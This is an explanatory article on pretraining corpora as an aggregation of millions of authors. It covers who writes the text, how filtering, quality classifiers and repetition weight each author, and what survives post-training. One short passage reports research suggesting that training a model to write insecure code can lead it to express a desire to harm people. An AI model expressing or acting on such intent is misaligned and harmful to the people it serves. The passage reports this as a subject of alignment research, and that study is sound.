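# Pretraining corpora as an aggregation of millions of authors: who wrote them, how training weighs them, and what survives in the finished model

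## What does it mean to call a training corpus an aggregation of authors?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some words, it assigns a probability to each piece of text that might come next, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers by repeatedly using those probabilities to choose the next piece. The model first learns the probabilities from its pretraining corpus, which is largely web pages, along with code, academic papers, forum threads and other writing by millions of people. Few of those people wrote with a language model in mind, but their text is where a model first learns which opinions go together, how people justify themselves and what a reply to a question looks like.

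Training can be described as aggregation because it combines many people's writing into a single model. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, usually ask whose wishes a model serves once it is in use. The idea of aggregation draws attention to the earlier stage of training and to the writers, who are neither the model's users nor its developers.

### From corpus to assistant

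The public knows little about how companies build the most advanced models, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, so open projects give the clearest view. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one family of models from start to finish, including the data and the intermediate versions. The team collected 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text and drew a training mix of about 6 trillion from them. A token is the unit that a model reads and predicts, either a word or part of one.

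In pretraining, the model repeatedly receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary being the next one. The training software then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the text. Suppose the text runs "She poured the tea into the" and the author wrote "cup". A model that gave "cup" a probability of 0.5 incurs a penalty of about 0.7, and a model that gave it 0.01 incurs about 4.6. The software adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink the penalty. The text is the only answer key, so the right answer is whatever the author wrote, even if the author was mistaken, joking or writing lines for a villain.

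Olmo 3's developers first trained it on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of this data. In a second stage, called "midtraining", they used 100 billion tokens chosen to improve its mathematics, code and general knowledge. They then trained it on long documents, which produced the finished base model.

A base model continues a prompt, which is often different from answering it. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives an example from the base model GPT-3. Given the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences," GPT-3 continued with four similar requests, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a reasonable prediction, since a line like that may well come from a list of similar lines. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 after further training, began to explain that people went to the moon. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research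 at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is very different from safely doing what a user wants.

Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. For InstructGPT, people first wrote examples of good responses and the model learned to imitate them, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People then compared pairs of the model's outputs. OpenAI used those comparisons to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely. This is one form of preference optimisation. Another form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the assistant directly on the compared pairs, without a separate reward model. Developers often add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a fixed earlier version,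 the reference model. Olmo 3 went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, much of it on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer.

Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe, lists 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs. About 302,000 of the examples come from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and roughly 270,000 more come from four sets of mathematics problems, so a good part of this material teaches skills and has no obvious bearing on values. OpenAI put InstructGPT's post-training at under 2% of the computation and data of pretraining. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days on the base model and 9 on post-training, including repeated runs at different settings. These proportions are a poor guide to influence,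 because a little well-aimed training can change behaviour a great deal. OpenAI's raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### Many judgments, one output

To aggregate here means to combine many people's judgments or preferences into one result, as an election does. Social choice theorists, who study the rules for doing this, have long known that the same ballots can produce different winners under different rules. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options.

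| Ranking, best to worst | Voters |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 |
| A, C, B | 4 |
| B, C, A | 9 |
| C, A, B | 4 |
| C, B, A | 2 |

The Borda count awards two points for each first place and one for each second place, and C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is C, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options in pairs, and here the majorities form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A). The method drops the narrowest majority, A's one-vote win over B, so B wins. Anyone who combines opinions has chosen a rule for doing so, even if they don't think of it as one.

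Conitzer and colleagues apply this to post-training. The usual method assumes that raters' comparisons reflect one true reward function, plus noise. When raters disagree because they want different things, the method treats the disagreement as error and so aggregates their preferences in an opaque way.

Pretraining also combines many people, but it has no single winner. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) shows this with a toy experiment. It uses a made-up encyclopedia with three types of author. One type believes a set of statements A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes both sets, including their contradictions. Each article has a single author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles without any information about who wrote them. Of the articles the network then generated, 31% fitted an A author, 33% fitted a B author and 36% fitted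 only the author who believes everything. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A articles, the network produced A statements 89% of the time. The network as a whole had no consistent belief about the toy world, but it had learned the three types of author and roughly how often each one writes.

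Andreas grants that real models infer their authors much less cleanly. But Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, similarly describe base models as mixtures over human speakers. The context narrows down who might be talking, and the model predicts what such people would say next. Whether this amounts to a vote weighted by volume of text depends on the mathematics of the training objective. In a mixture, minority views keep some share of the probability. Aggregation starts to look like an election with a winner only in post-training, which Kang and colleagues describe as aiming for a single consistent voice.

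### One principal, or millions

Much alignment research starts from a simpler picture, also used in economics, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent that might do something else. On one common definition, an AI system is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what that operator wants. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt describes this as "single-single" alignment, between one AI agent and one person. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger suggest that researchers have favoured this case because getting a system to do what even one person wants is still hard, which makes it a natural place to start. Their single stakeholder can also be an institution if it is unified enough to model as one person, though they don't settle when that is true.

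Other writers have added principals. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the developer, the deploying organisation, the operator and the end user may all have a claim on an agent's behaviour, and their interests may conflict. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites formal work in which no single objective can satisfy every stakeholder. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) treats having multiple principals as a separate source of misalignment, alongside badly specified objectives and unequal information. LaCroix counts the people a system affects as principals, as well as the companies that build it.

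A corpus complicates even this wider picture because its authors, as authors, asked nothing of the system, unlike users, operators and developers. Yet their text shaped it before any of the others gave an instruction. The objective that developers program in pretraining, next-token prediction, has no moral content. The patterns of praise and blame that a base model reproduces come from the text. LaCroix contrasts human agents, who bring their own values to a job, with artificial agents, whose "values" are the objectives that people program into them, but this contrast looks too neat for language models. A developer who later trains the model to serve one principal is working with material that other people supplied.

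This does not make the authors principals, because a person can influence a system without having any claim on its service. What developers owe to authors is a separate moral question.

### Three claims and one adjective

The thesis that a corpus is an unacknowledged aggregation of its authors contains three claims:

1. Training combines the authors by some rule, which gives some of them more influence than others.
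2. The authors are a skewed sample of humanity.
3. The result persists in the finished model, after post-training.

Any of these could fail while the others hold. A representative corpus would still need a combining rule. A badly skewed corpus might leave little trace on a model's values if post-training overwrote them. And a finished model could lean towards the values of English speakers for reasons that have little to do with its corpus. OpenAI thought InstructGPT leaned that way because its training to follow instructions was in English. So a survey that finds Western values in an assistant does not, by itself, show that those values persisted from the corpus.

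The claims also call for different evidence. Mathematics and controlled experiments like Andreas's can show how training combines authors. Demographic data can show who writes online, and collecting it doesn't require training a model. To test persistence, researchers have to compare the same model at successive stages. *Represented but misread* (2026) does this with six open base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. For three of them, the developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. One line of Olmo 3 goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, which helps separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of SFT.

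"Unacknowledged" applies to both the authors and the rule. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, attribute the texts behind a model to "myriad authors, unaware of the model". They add that a corpus inherits the positions its texts enact, which may differ from what the authors believed or intended. For example, a novelist who writes a convincing bigot adds the bigot's sentences to the corpus. Authors who object can do little beyond opting out or going to court. A growing number of authors, however, write with models in mind. Some publish text designed to provoke particular behaviour in language models, and Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into Olmo 3's midtraining data. Even a base model may therefore have learned from text that someone prepared to influence models.

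Developers set the rule when they pick data, and they pick it for reasons other than fair representation. Ettinger and colleagues guided their decisions with benchmarks of what the base model could do, and they repeated text that they rated as high in quality. Their stated purpose was capability, and they did not mention fair representation, though each of these choices also changes how much a given author counts. For post-training, by contrast, OpenAI said that InstructGPT followed the preferences of its hired labellers, the researchers who instructed them and, to some extent, its customers. It found that labellers who had produced no training data liked the outputs about as much, but warned that none of this guaranteed a fit with any broader group. It gave no such account of the people whose internet text had trained GPT-3.

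### Knowledge, style, values and dispositions

A model's knowledge includes information about what different people believe. It might accurately predict what a Catholic bishop and a secular libertarian would each write about euthanasia, while its own default answer matches neither. *Represented but misread* examines a version of this gap between what a model represents and what it reads out, and argues that post-training changes how the model reads out what it represents. If that is right, an assistant could retain a detailed picture of its authors and express little of it.

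Kang and colleagues compared seven open base models with their instruction-tuned versions on five collections of conversations. The tuned versions could predict their own outputs very well and human replies much less well, whereas the base models predicted both about equally well. This is good evidence that post-training makes a model's style less like human writing, but weak evidence about its values, because a curt answer and an effusive one can recommend the same thing.

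A model's expressed values are the positions it states when asked, while its dispositions are what it tends to do across situations, including when nobody asks. Questionnaires measure expressed values, and not always well. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite a finding that the framing of the context explains about 90% of the variation in models' answers to a political compass test. A score from such a test may reflect the set-up more than any stable tendency of the model.

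In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a base model learns to simulate many characters, real and fictional, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They note that a base model already works as a rudimentary assistant if the prompt opens with examples of helpful conversations. They also use the idea to explain why training a model to write insecure code can lead it to express a desire to harm people. Someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in general, and the corpus contains such people. On this view, many of the dispositions a model learns from the corpus would survive post-training, because post-training selects a character the model learned there. Anthropic, where the three work, is less sure how complete the explanation is. Post-training might also give models goals that belong to no character, and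 longer, more intensive post-training might make them less like characters altogether.

Inconsistent behaviour is especially hard to interpret. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) considers what to conclude when an edit to a single belief in a model fails to carry over to other contexts. The editing method may be at fault, the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or it may be imitating authors who disagree, as pretraining taught it to. Similarly, a model that gives two answers to one moral question may have no stable position, or it may be accurately reproducing the views of two groups of authors.

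## Who writes the text that models learn from?

No survey covers the writers of a whole pretraining corpus. Researchers know about them mostly from studies of single websites that many corpora draw on, especially Wikipedia and Reddit. Organisations produced these studies for other purposes, such as supporting Wikipedia's volunteers or informing Reddit's investors.

A site's readers, its account holders and the people who write most of its text can be quite different groups. A model learns only from the text, so the heaviest writers matter most, and researchers know least about them. Wikipedia's readers and editors, for example, differ in gender. In a 2023 survey by the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts the site, about 63% of readers identified as men. Among editors, the figure is about 80%.

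### Wikipedia

The figures on editors come from *Community Insights*, a survey the Wikimedia Foundation has run every two years since 2020. In the latest published edition, which collected data in March and April 2024, 14% of editors identified as women, 5% as gender diverse and 80% as men, according to Wiki Education, a non-profit that brings students into editing. Wiki Education's *Diversifying Wikipedia's U.S. editors* (2023) reports 13% women and 80% men for the previous edition. According to the project page for *Community Insights 2026*, the Foundation sent out its next survey on 16 April 2026 and has not yet published the results.

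Editors choose whether to answer, and the Foundation can't know the gender of those who ignore the invitation. It weights the answers it gets, but this corrects only for things it knows about everyone it invited, such as their editing record. In 2013, Benjamin Mako Hill and Aaron Shaw compared an earlier opt-in survey of Wikipedia users with a national survey of American readers to estimate how likely different kinds of people were to respond. Their correction raised the estimated share of women among adult American editors from 17.8% to 22.7%, and the worldwide share from 12.7% to 16.1%.

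A more recent survey of readers and contributors also found a somewhat more even gender balance than Community Insights did. The Signpost (2024), Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, took that result from the unweighted raw data. The true share of women may therefore be a few points above 14%, but is very unlikely to be near half.

In the United States, 16–18% of editors identify as women. Wiki Education reports that 3% of American editors are Black and 3.2% are Hispanic, compared with 14.2% and 19.5% of the population. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Community Insights/2018 Report/Contributors* (2018) found that 85% of editors had some education beyond secondary school, and that the most active editors had slightly more education than the rest.

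English is the largest of Wikipedia's language editions, but counts of its active editors differ widely. Seets, Lieb and Smith (2026) report in *Wikipedia at 25* that Wikipedia has more than 600,000 active users, meaning people with an account who edited in the last 30 days. They put 45% of them on the English edition, which would be about 270,000 people. Pimienta (2025), in *Wikimedia Multilingualism*, counts only about 107,000, or 29% of the active editors in the editions listed there. Both use Wikipedia's own statistics, and neither explains a gap this large.

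Pimienta also divides the number of editors by the number of people who speak each language, including as a second language.

| Wikipedia edition | Active editors | Editors per million speakers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 107,458 | 70 |
| German | 38,598 | 290 |
| French | 38,502 | 120 |
| Japanese | 28,667 | 230 |
| Chinese | 17,522 | 10 |
| Persian | 11,164 | 140 |
| Hebrew | 8,337 | 890 |
| Norwegian | 2,105 | 390 |

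The English Wikipedia is large because so many people speak English and because some of its editors have another first language, not because English speakers are especially keen editors. Mainland China has blocked Wikipedia since 2019, which helps explain the low Chinese figure. Hindi is the third most spoken language, yet its edition has 1,666 active editors, a fifth as many as the Hebrew edition.

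### Reddit

Posts from Reddit, a collection of discussion forums, are a common source of conversational text for training. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Social Media in 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,511 American adults between January and June 2026. About a quarter said they use Reddit (27% of men and 23% of women). Since American adults are almost evenly split between men and women, roughly 54% of American Reddit users are men, a far smaller imbalance than among Wikipedia's editors.

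Reddit use varies much more by age and education. Among adults under 30, 40% use it, compared with 6% of those aged 65 or over. The figure is 36% for college graduates and 12% for people with a high school education or less. Use also rises with income, and Pew Research Center found it more common among Democrats and those who lean Democratic (32%) than among Republicans and those who lean Republican (20%).

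Pew recruits by post, which avoids the worst of the self-selection in opt-in surveys. For the previous year's edition, *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025*, Pew mailed 18,800 households, had a response rate of 29%, and weighted the answers to match census figures on age, gender, education and race (Gottfried and Park, 2025). But the survey asks whether people ever use Reddit, so someone who once read a thread counts as much as someone who posts every day. Men might make up a much larger share of posters than of readers, and no public survey seems to settle this.

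Reddit's user base has also changed quickly. In Britain, Ofcom's *Digital differences between men and women revealed* (2024) described the site as "male-skewed". More recently, Eastern Eye's *Reddit overtakes TikTok to become UK's fourth most popular social media platform* reported that women made up more than half of British users, after the share of internet users who visit the site rose from a third in 2023 to three in five. The two sources may measure use differently. But if the newcomers are disproportionately women, a corpus full of older posts will reflect a more male user base than today's.

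Company figures give a little information about where writers live. Reddit had 130.3 million daily users in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*. That total includes people who never log in, though posting requires an account. A year earlier, when the total was 116 million, EMARKETER's *Reddit revenues jump 68%, but US audience growth cools* counted 23.1 million logged-in daily users in the US. Only some of these people write anything on a given day.

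A site's share of international readers probably overstates its share of international authors. In Reddit's *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), executives described machine translation into 30 languages as a major driver of growth outside the United States. A reader in Brazil may be reading a Portuguese translation of a post that an American wrote in English.

### Code, books and news

The evidence, though old, suggests that the people who write code are overwhelmingly men. In the 2022 developer survey by Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, about 92% of respondents were men and 5% were women. Stack Overflow then dropped the question about gender. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, found 95% men and 3% women in its 2017 survey of open-source contributors. Both surveys were opt-in, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the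 true balance could be near even only if women were many times less likely than men to respond.

For books, by contrast, the economist Joel Waldfogel estimated that women were writing more than half of new titles in the United States by 2020, up from about a fifth in 1970. Ted Underwood, David Bamman and Sabrina Lee found in 2018 that women's share of English-language fiction had earlier fallen, from about half in the middle of the nineteenth century to only about a quarter by the middle of the twentieth. The sex balance of a book collection therefore depends heavily on its dates and genres. No one appears to have studied the demographics of authors in the book collections that AI developers have used.

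In 2020, volunteers for the Global Media Monitoring Project coded a day's news stories in more than 100 countries and found that women reported about 40% of those in newspapers, television and radio. Editors, news agencies and press officers also supply wording without always appearing in the byline, and in state media the real author may be a government. No comparable figures exist for the news pages in a typical training corpus.

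### Languages and countries

Many corpora begin with Common Crawl, a non-profit's free archive of web pages. According to its published statistics, English was the main language of somewhat over 40% of pages in crawls from 2024 and 2025, and no other language accounted for much more than 6%. About 1.5 billion people, or around 18% of humanity, speak English as a first or second language, so English's share of the pages is more than twice its speakers' share of the world population.

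German and Japanese are further out of proportion. Under 2% of the world's people speak each language, but each accounts for around 5% or 6% of the pages. About 14% of people speak Mandarin, while about 5% of the crawl is in Chinese. The shortfall is largest for some South Asian languages. About 7% of people speak Hindi, but only about 0.2% of the pages are in Hindi.

These are shares of the raw crawl, and developers' filters change them before training. They are also shares of pages, so a long essay counts the same as a shop's returns policy.

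Language gives only a rough idea of where authors live. In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in C4, an English-language corpus that Google researchers had filtered from Common Crawl. They located the servers for a large sample of its pages and found that 51% of the pages were hosted in the United States. India has the second-largest population of English speakers but hosted only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Pakistan, Nigeria and the Philippines hosted far fewer still. The Indian figure is probably too low, since a blogger in Mumbai may rent space on an American server, but the error would have to be very large for the pages to reflect where English speakers live.

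### How few people write most of the text

According to Seets and colleagues, more than 15 million registered users have edited English Wikipedia. By either count above, fewer than 2% of them are active in a given month.

The words are even more concentrated. In 2007 Reid Priedhorsky and colleagues traced each word of English Wikipedia to the editor who added it, then counted how often readers viewed a page containing that word. By this measure, the top 0.1% of editors had contributed 44% of what people read, and the top 10% had contributed 86%. The measure favours people who write on popular subjects, so it is an imperfect guide to a corpus, where an article nobody visits may count as much as a famous one.

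Forums show a similar pattern. In 2014, Trevor van Mierlo examined four online health support groups with about 64,000 members in total and found that the most active 1% had written roughly three-quarters of the posts. Support groups for people trying to stop drinking or smoking may be unusual. Even so, a survey that counted every member of these groups equally would mostly describe people who wrote little of the archive.

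When authorship is this concentrated, a headcount can be badly misleading. If women are 14% of a site's editors and write half as much per head as everyone else, they supply about 7.5% of the text. If they write twice as much, they supply about 25%. The Community Insights figures are compatible with either case.

Long-standing contributors also influence text they didn't write. Wikipedia administrators can delete pages and block other editors. Denina, Aliprandi and colleagues (2026) found in *Wikipedia Community Health Dashboards* that 142 of 168 grants of administrator rights on the German edition went to people who had joined between 2001 and 2010. The Italian edition has had more turnover among its most active editors, with newer groups gradually replacing the early ones, so an ageing core is not inevitable.

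### English-speaking, Western, male and online-active

People who describe the authors of training data tend to reach for these four adjectives, and the evidence behind them is uneven.

The best-documented trait of these writers is that they speak English, because researchers can check it from the text itself, without a survey. Software can misjudge a page's language, particularly for languages with little text online, but such errors could not explain the gap between the amounts of English and Hindi text.

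A large majority of the people who write code and Wikipedia are male. Current American Reddit users are only slightly more male than female, though the people who wrote the older posts may have been more heavily male. Recent American books are not mostly written by men. Whether men wrote most of a whole corpus depends on how much of each source it contains, and there is hardly any evidence about the sex of the people who wrote the ordinary web pages that make up most of a crawl.

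Almost by definition, anyone who writes web pages is "online-active." A more useful claim is that a small group of very active people writes most of the text. Site records support this well for the few sites that researchers have examined, but they rarely include anything about who those people are. The label doesn't fit books, since many of their authors died before the web existed.

The label "Western" has the weakest documentation. It describes culture, but the available proxies are language and server location. Nigerian journalists and Filipino forum users write some of the English text, and many pages in Common Crawl are in Japanese or Russian and fit the label poorly, if at all. The label is probably right for English text, given the size of the imbalance Dodge and colleagues found, but nobody has measured this directly by asking authors where they live or grew up.

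"Educated" arguably belongs on the list as a fifth adjective. American college graduates are three times as likely to use Reddit as Americans with a high school education or less, and most Wikipedia editors surveyed by the Wikimedia Foundation had studied beyond secondary school. Psychologists already include education in WEIRD, their acronym for the Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations that are overrepresented in their research.

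### Text that machines write

All of these figures assume that a person wrote the text, which was never entirely true. The second-largest Wikipedia by number of articles is in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines with about 21 million speakers. That edition has 6.1 million articles, and Seets and colleagues attribute much of its growth to Lsjbot, a program by the Swedish linguist Sverker Johansson that generates articles in Cebuano and Swedish. A developer who counted articles to judge how well a corpus represents Cebuano speakers would largely be counting Lsjbot's output. Automated programs also make nearly 40% of all edits to Wikipedia, though many of these are chores such as fixing links.

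Language models have made machine-written text much more common. Graphite, a marketing firm, ran 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl through an AI detector and estimated in 2025 that about half of newly published articles had been mainly AI-written since late 2024. Ahrefs, another marketing firm, examined 900,000 new web pages from April 2025. It found some AI text on about 74% of them, but only 2.5% appeared to be entirely AI-written. Such estimates depend heavily on what counts as AI-written, and detectors make mistakes in both directions. Most new pages seem to mix human and AI writing.

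Sites with active editors appear to have less AI-generated text. Creston Brooks and colleagues estimated in 2024 that around 5% of new English Wikipedia articles contained a substantial amount of it. AI-generated text also makes up a much larger share of new pages than of a whole corpus, because corpora include decades of earlier writing.

Someone who asks a chatbot for an article and posts it chooses the subject and perhaps the opinion, but the wording comes from a model trained on earlier authors' writing and then post-trained by a company. A later model trained on that article learns indirectly from those earlier authors again, and also from the company's raters and researchers. Demographic surveys of a website's users can't detect this because the account still belongs to the person who posted.

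AI may also change who writes. Human visits to Wikipedia in 2025 were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024, which the Wikimedia Foundation attributes to generative AI and to AI summaries in search results. Fewer visitors could eventually mean fewer new editors, though there is little sign of this in the totals so far. Pimienta counted 27% more active editors across all languages in 2025 than in 2021.

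## How do filtering and weighting decide whose text counts?

Most of the text that crawlers collect never reaches a model, and developers show the model some of the rest several times. How much an author counts in pretraining therefore depends on more than how much they wrote. A rough measure is effective weight:

effective weight = text written × share retained × number of passes

An author's effective weight is the number of their words that developers keep, multiplied by the number of passes, or full runs through the text during training. Suppose two bloggers each write 100,000 words. If developers keep half of the first blogger's text and train on it twice, her effective weight is 100,000 words. If they keep a tenth of the second blogger's text and train on it once, his is 10,000. Dividing an author's effective weight by the total for all authors gives that author's share of training.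 This share measures exposure rather than learning, since a model may gain less from the second pass than from the first.

### Languages and banned words

Developers often start filtering by checking a page's address. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million domains, aimed mainly at fraudulent and adult sites. The Falcon developers found that commonly used blocklists also caught popular blogging platforms. OSCAR's developers took the adult-content list for their multilingual corpus from a collection normally used to control internet access in schools, according to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022).

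Next, software estimates the probability that a page is in the language the developers want. A cut-off of 50% is common for English, but Google's C4 corpus used 99%. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested how such filters affect different authors. They found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted the owner's subject, occupation and country from it, and paired it with another page from the same site. They then ran four language filters and six quality filters on the paired pages.

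One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. All four language filters gave Asian sites the lowest scores, even after the researchers adjusted for subject and length. Sometimes the filters mistook the names of people, places or products for another language. Other pages did contain two languages, so if a shopkeeper in Taipei adds a Chinese translation to an English page, a filter may remove the whole page. The study probably understates the problem, because it covers only pages that had already passed a loose test for English.

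C4's builders also dropped every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine's autocomplete suggestions clean. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 without this step and compared the two versions. The list had removed 8% of documents but 21% of tokens, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. When they sorted 100,000 of the removed documents by subject, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, law and politics. Among the identity terms they checked, words for sexual orientations were the most strongly associated with removal. In hand-checked samples of removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

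The best-known result of this audit is that the list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in white-aligned English. These labels came from a classifier trained on tweets, and later work casts doubt on them. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English to check C4 documents that the same classifier had labelled as their dialect. Even where the classifier was at least 90% confident, the speakers found features of the dialect in only 23% of documents. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The 42% therefore partly reflects the removal of pages about hip hop, whoever wrote them. The list probably did remove African American English at a higher rate than white-aligned English, though, since Deas and colleagues also found that it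 lowered the frequency of every grammatical feature of the dialect they looked for.

### Reddit votes as a test of quality

Besides using blocklists to remove unwanted pages, developers can select the pages they want. To build WebText, the corpus used to train GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, OpenAI's researchers collected pages linked in Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, roughly upvotes minus downvotes. Checking a whole crawl by hand would have been far too expensive, according to Radford, Wu and colleagues in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, so they took the votes as a sign that people had found a link interesting, educational or just funny. The rule produced 45 million links and, after deduplication and cleaning, about 8 million documents. The cleaning removed non-English pages, according to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, written by people who later rebuilt the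 corpus.

Reddit's voters, who were disproportionately young and male, chose pages written mostly by other people, who had no say in the vote. A Reddit post starts with one point, so votes from two other users could be enough to admit a page, but an article that nobody posted could not be included. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) found in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* that 1% of the 311,000 domains in an open copy of WebText supplied 75% of its documents. The voters often chose work by professional journalists, and the BBC and the Guardian supplied the most documents, at about 1.5% each.

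### Scoring the rest of the web

For GPT-3, OpenAI extended this choice to Common Crawl. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, describes a simple classifier trained to tell WebText, Wikipedia and books from unfiltered web pages. It gave each page a score *s* between 0 and 1. The researchers kept a page if a random number, drawn from a Pareto distribution with parameter 9, was greater than 1 − *s*. In the software they used, the probability of keeping a page was (2 − *s*)⁻⁹. A page that scored 1 was always kept, while the chance was 42% for a score of 0.9, 2.6% for 0.5 and 0.2% for 0.

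OpenAI did not release the classifier, so Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it from the description. They ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers, because they could match each school to official data about its area. In a regression on 968 schools, larger schools and those in richer, more urban and better-educated areas had higher average scores. Each effect was modest. Scores were 1 percentage point higher where home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with a degree was 17 points higher. A school in an entirely rural county scored about 7 points lower than one in an entirely urban county. Together, the factors explained only 14% of the variation in scores.

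However, small differences in score matter more than they seem to, because a page's chance of being kept rises steeply with its score. Lowering an article's score from 0.40 to 0.33 cuts that chance by about a third, from about 1.5% to 1.0%.

The scores also had little to do with what readers usually mean by quality. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and those they rate as unreliable. In essays from an English-language exam, the essay question predicted the classifier's score far better than the examiners' mark did. Pulitzer-winning poems and plays tended to score lower than fan fiction. Subject made a large difference. School opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the election scored 35 points higher than those about food.

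Richer schools may therefore score higher partly because of what their students write about, which the regression on schools did not account for. Lucy and colleagues also found that subject generally affected quality scores more than location did. They scored pages with a classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit. When they kept only the top-scoring 10% of all pages, 43% of game developers' pages survived. When they removed only the bottom 10%, they lost 31% of home inspectors' pages. People in more prestigious occupations scored slightly higher, but a country's wealth made no significant difference.

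All ten filters kept individuals' pages more often than organisations', although the researchers had expected the opposite because organisations can afford editors. One widely used set of rules, based on features such as length, repetition and common English words, removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations'. The study tested each filter separately, whereas developers apply several in sequence, and it did not measure owners' race or gender.

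### Duplicates, mixture weights and repetition

Developers also remove duplicates. Without this step, a press release that 200 sites copied would count 200 times, so deduplication mostly reduces the weight of news agencies, advertisers and other widely copied authors. For GPT-3, deduplication shrank the datasets by about 10% on average.

Developers then decide how much of the training mix each source should supply. The table shows the figures for GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on 300 billion tokens. The last column is the number of passes over each source divided by the number over Common Crawl.

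| Source | Tokens available | Share of training mix | Passes | Weight per token relative to Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered) | 410 billion | 60% | 0.44 | 1.0 |
| WebText2 (expanded WebText) | 19 billion | 22% | 2.9 | 6.6 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 8% | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 8% | 0.43 | 1.0 |
| Wikipedia (English) | 3 billion | 3% | 3.4 | 7.7 |

Each Wikipedia token counted 7.7 times as much as a token from Common Crawl (3.4 ÷ 0.44). Common Crawl still supplied most of the training text because it was so much larger.

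That comparison covers only pages that survived filtering. OpenAI cut the crawl from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes, about 1.3% of its original size. If almost all of Wikipedia survived, a Wikipedia token had roughly 600 times the effective weight of a token in the raw crawl (3.4 ÷ (0.013 × 0.44)). Much of the raw crawl is menus, advertising and spam, so a thoughtful blogger would have been at less of a disadvantage than this ratio suggests.

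Reddit's voters influenced GPT-3 in two ways. The pages they chose made up 22% of the training mix, and the classifier that scored Common Crawl was trained partly on those pages. OpenAI's researchers thanked the people who upvoted the content, along with the millions who wrote it.

Other developers made similar choices. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) lists 3.6 passes over Reddit-linked pages and 3.2 over Wikipedia. *LLaMA* (2023) reports 2.45 passes over Wikipedia and about one over most other data for Meta's first LLaMA model. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text. In the last phase of training, its developers made two passes over open-access books, 0.3 over web pages and 0.1 over a large collection of academic papers. A token in a book counted almost 7 times as much as one on a web page and 20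 times as much as one in an academic paper. Prestige alone can't explain these weights, because developers also repeat small sources and sample from large ones so that no single source dominates.

### Open pipelines since 2025

Recent open projects rely heavily on two quality classifiers from 2024 that favor different kinds of text. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, built the FineWeb-Edu corpus with a classifier that scores how educational a page is. *SmolLM2* (2025) explains that this classifier was trained on ratings by one of Meta's Llama 3 models. The other classifier comes from DataComp for Language Models (DCLM), a research project on choosing training data. Its examples of good text were answers to instructions, many written by GPT-4, and popular posts from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Reddit voters therefore still help decide whose text is selected, and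 language models now do too.

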